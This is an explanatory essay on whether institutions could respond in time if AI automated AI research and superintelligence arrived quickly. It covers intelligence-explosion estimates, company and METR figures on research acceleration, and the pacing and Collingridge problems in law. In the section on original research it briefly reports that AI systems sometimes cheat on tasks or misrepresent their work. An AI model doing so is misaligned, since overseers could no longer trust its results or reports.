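# Is society ready for a rapid arrival of superintelligent AI?

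## What would it mean for a society to be ready?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, from physics and law to persuasion and military planning. No publicly known system meets that description, though several companies are working towards one. If they succeeded within a few years, governments, courts, emergency services, professions and ordinary people would have very little time to respond. A society would be ready if its institutions and people could respond in that time.

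Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. This takes a lot of research, in which people write code, design experiments, run them on large numbers of chips and judge the results. In recursive self-improvement, AI takes over this work and builds its own more capable successors with little or no human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can do this fully autonomously. The company said AI had not reached that point and might never reach it.

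An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that humanity would need no further inventions, provided the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

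Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successors, would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast. Even if AI designed all its successors, progress could be slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last or if experiments had to wait for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the frictions that might slow recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, after more years of ordinary progress.

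In December 2026, AI has not reached recursive self-improvement, but it does much of the work that leads there. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents between four and eight hours still required someone to step in at least once. People inside these companies now say openly that the world is not ready. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind*, "I am concerned no one is prepared." More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026,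 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### A race between two delays

Whether they are right depends on what "prepared" means. Readiness, as used here, is the ability to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out before the harm happens or the choice disappears. Two delays determine it. Let H be the time between the appearance of a new capability and the moment when it does harm or closes off a choice. Let R be the time that society needs to respond:

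R = time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to adapt

A society is ready for that capability if R is shorter than H.

An epidemic illustrates the four steps. Noticing means that a doctor sees an odd cluster of pneumonia cases, a laboratory identifies a new virus and somebody tells the health ministry. Ministers then have to decide, on thin evidence, whether to close schools or restrict travel. Acting means getting tests, nurses and vaccines to the places where people are falling ill. Adapting usually takes longest, because hospitals have to rearrange their wards, employers have to rewrite their sick-leave rules and everyone else has to change their habits.

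Suppose 100 people carry the virus and the number doubles every five days. A ministry that takes thirty days to decide will face 6,400 cases, because the number will have doubled six times. Some options are lost well before the hospitals fill. A team that can trace the contacts of 100 patients cannot trace those of 6,400, so containment may no longer be possible by then, even though most people haven't yet met anyone who is ill.

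It follows that no society is simply ready or unready. The same ministry might cope well with a virus that doubled every month. Excellence at one step also doesn't make up for failure at another. Even excellent disease surveillance is of little use if the cabinet cannot agree on what to do. Governments can save time by doing part of the work beforehand, such as stockpiling masks, passing emergency powers or settling which signs will trigger which measures. Chan and colleagues recommend this for AI. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. Some legal and physical safeguards take years to set up, and they would be finished too late if work began only once the capability existed.

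AI could shorten both delays, but not equally. It might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. In computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, Chan and colleagues think that defenders could keep pace. In general, R shrinks least where the response depends on factories, transport or many people changing what they do.

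### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology have studied the slowness of R for decades. They call it the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) discusses the problem with a focus on nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing, and identifies two separate causes.

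Legislators write laws for the world as it stands. In 1990 the US Congress imposed requirements on states with smog, scaled to how far each state exceeded the ozone limit, which was then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it was measured. The scaled requirements, which were tied to the old limit, no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

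The other cause is that institutions have become slower. Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session and often act only after a disaster. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis for their rules to survive in court. Courts are slow too. In 2001, the appeals judges in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that they were ruling on conduct six years old, and that six years "seems like an eternity" in the computer industry.

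Marchant and colleagues describe several of their examples as anecdotal, and they acknowledge a dispute about how far rulemaking has really slowed. An outdated law can also be too strict rather than too lax. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996, so the law was too strict for most of that time. Courts are also slow partly by design, because people need to be able to predict what the law will be. Still, the cases suggest that R is roughly years, and sometimes decades, when the response has to be a legal one.

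Societies can tolerate that kind of delay with food additives, but far more would change during the same delay if superintelligent AI arrived suddenly. If AI progress became twelve times faster, so that a year's worth took a month, a six-year lawsuit would span 72 years of progress at the old pace.

In principle, there are two ways to close the gap: slowing the technology or making the law more adaptable. Marchant and colleagues thought slowing it was highly unlikely given the historical record, especially for technologies of great economic or military value. AI has both kinds of value, so their objection applies. Yet Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, has said the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that "societal structures" and safety research could keep up, according to Scientific American.

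### The Collingridge dilemma

Slow law would matter less if lawmakers could foresee a technology's harms, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that they usually cannot. In what is known as the Collingridge dilemma, while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

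Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. As the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after companies have turned it into products, scaled it up and embedded it in economic life, which also makes it hard to remove.

Useful regulation has to happen after people have learned something about a technology and before it is too entrenched to change. There is normally time for this, but a sudden arrival of superintelligent AI would leave less of it, because outsiders would learn later and the technology would become entrenched sooner. They would learn late because frontier developers use new models inside the company first, a practice known as internal deployment. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of AI research in this way without outsiders being able to see it.

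Companies would come to depend on AI agents early. Fortune reported that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because AI agents now handle much of that work. This is a small change, but people who do less and less of the research may lose the expertise to find and fix its faults, as Chan and colleagues also warn. A company in that position could not switch the agents off and carry on as before.

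Speed might help in one respect, because effects that arrive quickly are also noticed quickly. Regulators could learn more from an accident in the first months than from ten years of forecasts, provided that the early accidents are small.

Collingridge thought societies could still control technology, and, as Genus and Stirling recount, he wanted them to favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct. He advised keeping several options open, building systems that tolerate error and avoiding reliance on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this advice badly. A handful of companies build it, and they are committing more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. But a government that wants to intervene has the advantage of dealing with only a few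 companies.

### Preventing, steering and absorbing

A health ministry can try to prevent an epidemic, for instance through laboratory inspections. It can steer the course of an outbreak by vaccinating nurses first or isolating one city. It can also help the country absorb the harm by providing spare hospital beds and sick pay. The same distinction applies to AI. Prevention means keeping a dangerous capability from being developed or used. Steering means influencing which capabilities come first, who controls them and on what terms. Absorbing means suffering the harm and recovering from it, which writers on disasters call resilience.

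These abilities depend on different institutions, so a society can be good at one and poor at another. One country might license AI developers strictly but have hospitals that cannot function for a day without their computers. Another might have excellent hospitals, backup systems and unemployment insurance, but no say in what a foreign company trains. Most countries are closer to the second, at least in their influence over AI development, because they have no frontier developer within their borders.

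Calls for preparation often concern only one of the three. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws emphasize prevention. They believe a coordinated effort to pace development is probably the only thing that can avert a catastrophe. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs work on global AI risks at the Canadian think tank CIGI, also leaned toward prevention in February. In remarks carried by Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he argued that the whole world might have an interest in holding off on superintelligence until people can be sure of controlling it. Chan and colleagues recommend a broader effort. They want governments to see what happens inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects in case it comes anyway.

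The best use of effort depends a good deal on whether the harm is reversible. A country can recover from a week of failed payment systems, and more slowly from a wave of job losses, so the capacity to absorb such harms matters a lot. That capacity would be no help if people permanently lost control of AI. Prevention is fragile because every capable developer may have to hold back, and a single one that refuses can undo the restraint of the rest. Steering requires less, because it can work by changing the order in which developments arrive. Chan and colleagues give the example of models with strong biological abilities that appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards came first, the same models would pose a much smaller danger.

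## How fast could superintelligence arrive, and with how much warning?

How long society has to respond depends partly on who does AI research. As long as people do most of it, progress is limited by how fast they can work. If AI took over the work, that limit would disappear, and the shortest forecasts for superintelligence depend on this possibility. Chan and colleagues set out the argument in detail in September 2026. The twenty-two authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research, and academics who have long warned about the dangers.

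### How AI could speed up AI research

Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. If one of these companies trained an AI system that did AI research as well as a human expert and cost about as much to run as today's models, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed. To estimate how many, Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity of roughly ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens while working on research tasks for up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher.

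These AI researchers would look for better algorithms, training data and code. Some of their discoveries would make AI need less computing power, so the same chips could run more researchers, and others would make each researcher more capable. Both kinds would speed up the search for further improvements without anyone hiring people or buying chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

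Feedback of this kind is common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and this has not led to an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because people would do less and less of the work. Chip design tools speed up some steps, but engineers still do the rest, and their speed limits overall progress. In AI research, by contrast, each time AI takes over another task, the next software improvement speeds up a larger share of the process.

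Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, but that the newest systems are probably getting close to making that possible.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so further progress gets harder. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. If AI software is similar, a growing AI workforce might only keep progress steady, or progress might slow even as the workforce grows.

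Chan and colleagues describe this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, they will produce the next doubling in the same time as the last one. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

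The underlying equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and at lower values it speeds progress up by less, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

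Take the simple case of λ = 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling under full automation also took 4.5 months, the first five would take this long:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
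|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Third | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Total, for a 32-fold gain | about 33 | 22.5 | about 15 |

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Chan and colleagues rely on. Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times faster than it is today.

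This estimate is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals for r in three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, yet Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

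The true value of r could be lower or higher than these estimates. Developers were buying far more chips during the years the data cover, so some apparent software gains may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But r could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. If many mediocre researchers can't do the work of one genius, more capable AI would also help more than the equation allows. Economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

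An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The central estimates favour acceleration but are too rough to rule out deceleration. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Chips, data and slow experiments

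The equation includes only labour and ideas. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If they have to test at close to full scale, experiments will need more computing power with every generation of AI. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

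However, researchers can predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. A shortage of chips for experiments is probably the most serious unresolved objection to a very fast intelligence explosion, because millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips.

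Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster. Progress in biology could be slower because a model might have to wait for laboratory results.

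Some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times faster. If AI did 99%, it would go at most a hundred times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it implies that much of the acceleration could come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Anthropic's AI, Claude, already produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

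Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examined such bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using an economic model that covers hardware as well as software. They found that automating research can offset diminishing returns, because advances in one field help the others and a richer economy pays for more research. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks. But they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

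Training a new model also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if the time between generations stays fixed, progress cannot reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Progress could still be very fast. If each generation took three months and was twice as good as the last, AI would become 16 times better in a year. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

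### What the companies report

These arguments concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. Company figures give some idea of how close that is. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

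Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else, each becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive in a standard economic model. Kwa prefers about 2.5, because AI may write longer programs than necessary and people may ask it for code they don't need. Research also depends on chips. After accounting for them, Kwa estimates that a 2.8-fold gain for each researcher makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this analysis.

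Staff give higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR (2026) notes that surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments do.

Even an exact figure for individual productivity would leave the pace of AI progress uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a fortyfold gain if the observed one was fourfold. A fourfold gain would therefore come close to doubling the pace of AI progress by Redwood's estimate but fall far short by Anthropic's.

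Anthropic's measure of its own research work is more direct. By August, Claude was leading 26% of that work under only high-level human supervision. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a 0-to-5 automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. None of the work reached the top level, where AI needs no human involvement, but more than 90% was rated at least collaborative. The obvious weakness is that Claude was grading its own contribution.

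OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning AI that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, though this figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers had many more chips to use. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures might suggest.

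METR staff have since spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

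This is the best evidence so far that AI is already speeding up AI progress, because METR is independent and saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen. But it is far from conclusive. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, and even a doubling is well short of the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Lorica notes, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

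### Can AI do original research?

Besides writing code and running experiments, researchers have to choose questions, notice suspicious results and decide when to give up. If AI could not learn to make these judgments, people would still limit the pace of research, however much code AI wrote.

Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by showing Claude the work leading up to 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice, and asking it what to do next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. This was an easy standard to beat, because Anthropic had deliberately picked poor choices. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

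In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

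Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be laxer than at the main event. But they say that weaknesses persist. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

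Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers graded the results and rejected both. An accompanying post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Success at these may be weak evidence of an ability to do research in which even the goal is unclear.

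Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released newer models since July. Still, the results fit with what the companies report. Agents at OpenAI do very little high-level planning, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from small improvements rather than great ideas. Agents that can make such improvements could speed up research considerably, but by Amdahl's law the speedup would be limited as long as people still had to choose the problems and check the results.

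### When might it happen?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

There is much less agreement about dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that an AI model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. In February, Kwa used a simple model, published by METR, to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032. After METR's visit to Anthropic, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive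 self-improvement less than a year away.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing on its recent trend, AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but says it could if chips or electricity run short or if good research judgement needs a new kind of model.

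These forecasts concern different degrees of automation. OpenAI's target is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, whereas Mowshowitz means AI that builds its successors without people. Kwa's model lies in between, since people would still do 1% of the work, which by Amdahl's law could limit the overall speedup. Kwa's forecast also predates METR's visit to Anthropic, so it does not account for the acceleration METR found there.

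The disagreement matters less for readiness than it might seem, because even 2032 is only five or six years away and many legal responses take at least that long.

### What outsiders would see beforehand

The calculation by Chan and colleagues implies that clear warning of fast AI progress could come late. On their central figures, the pace of progress would take about 13 months to triple, then only four or five more months to reach ten times today's pace. In the first few months, the acceleration would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. After the first doubling of software quality, progress would be about 31% faster than at the start. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, so even investigators inside the company could easily miss a change of that size.

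Public tests may also stop working when people need them most. METR's best-known test measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Companies also deploy models internally first, so outsiders often test them late.

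AI companies' public reports can leave out important details. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate as far as anyone knew, but it gave readers little indication that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

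Anthropic uses an early warning threshold to judge when automated research has become more dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days later. At today's pace, AI makes a few months of progress during a delay of that length. If AI were advancing ten times faster, it would make as much progress in those 113 days as it now makes in about three years.

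Inspectors inside a company can catch mistakes that the public cannot. In the spring, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that the risks from automated research were low, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. But the public still has to take much of what inspectors find on trust. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up their own work.

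Disclosure has nevertheless improved. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic promises regular scrutiny by evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI also plans to keep publishing its figures. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google reports in its public description of Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automated AI research. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and existing reporting laws do not cover it well, so companies could disclose less just as competition between them intensifies.

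Some warning signs would be visible without any help from the companies. AI may far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics or computer security, well before it does so in general, and Chan and colleagues point out that this would give society more time. Clark expects that a small, cheap model will probably train its own successor before a frontier model does. Universities and other outside groups could try this themselves, and if they succeeded, no company could keep the warning secret.

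## If AI advances quickly, must society change as quickly?

Suppose AI takes over AI research and its abilities then grow many times faster than they do now. A hospital that wanted the newest system would still have to buy it, connect it to patient records, train the nurses and settle who pays when it makes a mistake. If every court, factory and ministry has to do something similar, society may have much more time to adapt than the pace of research suggests.

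The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but remained tools. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

### From invention to everyday use

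Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it (which they call innovation), and diffusion, in which people and organisations start using the products and rearrange their work around them. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, using the model to build a legal research tool is innovation, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

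Each step has its own delays. AI models can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, as Narayanan pointed out in a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A useful product has to work nearly every time, and its users have to learn when to trust it. Organisational change usually takes longest, because many people have to agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

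Their main historical example is the electric factory. Owners had designed their buildings around one large steam engine, and, as the technology publisher O'Reilly recounts, electrifying these factories brought little advantage at first. The large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and redesigned the factory floor. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station.

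AI reaches its users much faster than electricity did, but people with access to a technology may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI in some way, often to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

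These figures are now old. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows how suddenly such a barrier can disappear. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to select them automatically, and use rose dramatically without anyone having to retrain or reorganise. Barriers that come from liability, professional rules or the layout of a factory are harder to remove with a software update.

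AI experts have misjudged such barriers before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades.

For readiness, the most important part of the argument is about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. For instance, a regulator can refuse to approve a medical system, or a bank can require a human signature on large transfers. Because people can intervene at many such points, Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of development is less of a worry. They extend this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside the system and a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be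 wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Rapid progress in AI is therefore not, on its own, evidence against their prediction. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, and they wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

### Amdahl's law outside the laboratory

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work, applies to any process with a slow step. If a share p of the process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

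overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a process takes 100 days, with 80 days of analysis and paperwork and 20 days of waiting for something that nobody can hurry. If AI does the analysis and paperwork ten times faster, the whole process takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI does them instantly, the process still takes 20 days, which is only five times faster. After that, more intelligence can speed up the process only by shortening the wait.

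Anthropic expects AI to become far more capable, but it still applies the law to its own forecasts. It says more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" and cannot bring forward an election scheduled by the constitution. Recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production either. The company expects such bottlenecks to determine how fast life changes for most people, even if AI research runs at the speed of computers.

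Testing can severely limit how much AI speeds up drug development. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, four to find the compound and six to test it in people. If AI found the compound in an afternoon, the medicine would still take six years, which is only 1.7 times faster. A trial that measures whether patients are healthier after five years must last at least five years. Similarly, AI might design a factory overnight, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and the power company would have to connect the factory to the grid.

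In many professions, AI speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that earlier technology has already sped up the tasks AI is good at, while regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, the judge has more to read and the case may not end any sooner.

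Amdahl's law shows which step will delay a process, but not how long the delay will last, because it assumes that the step stays slow and that the process still needs it. Regulators might accept computer simulations in place of some drug tests, or hospitals might recruit patients faster. Anthropic thinks that more powerful AI could help people run better clinical trials, and that capable robots might follow soon after recursive self-improvement.

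Slow institutions also delay society's response to AI. A fixed election date, for example, delays any reform of government, including reforms that voters want because AI has gone wrong. Slow institutions therefore give society more time only if the danger also has to pass through them.

### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised parts of their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still think the speed at which society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They also still want resilience to be central to managing the risks, and call it the most neglected defence today.

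The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies see the power but overlook the bottlenecks. They say the same of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing professions and rules understand the bottlenecks well but treat them as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take the power and the bottlenecks equally seriously, and find that few others do.

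In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues now ask more of institutions, saying that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This does not contradict the earlier position, because keeping control of AI is a narrower task than adapting to it.

They also give recursive self-improvement much more attention. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, and because the field was nowhere close to it. The new organisation's first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, to give people early warning. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended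 ones, such as the research projects that AI agents failed in July.

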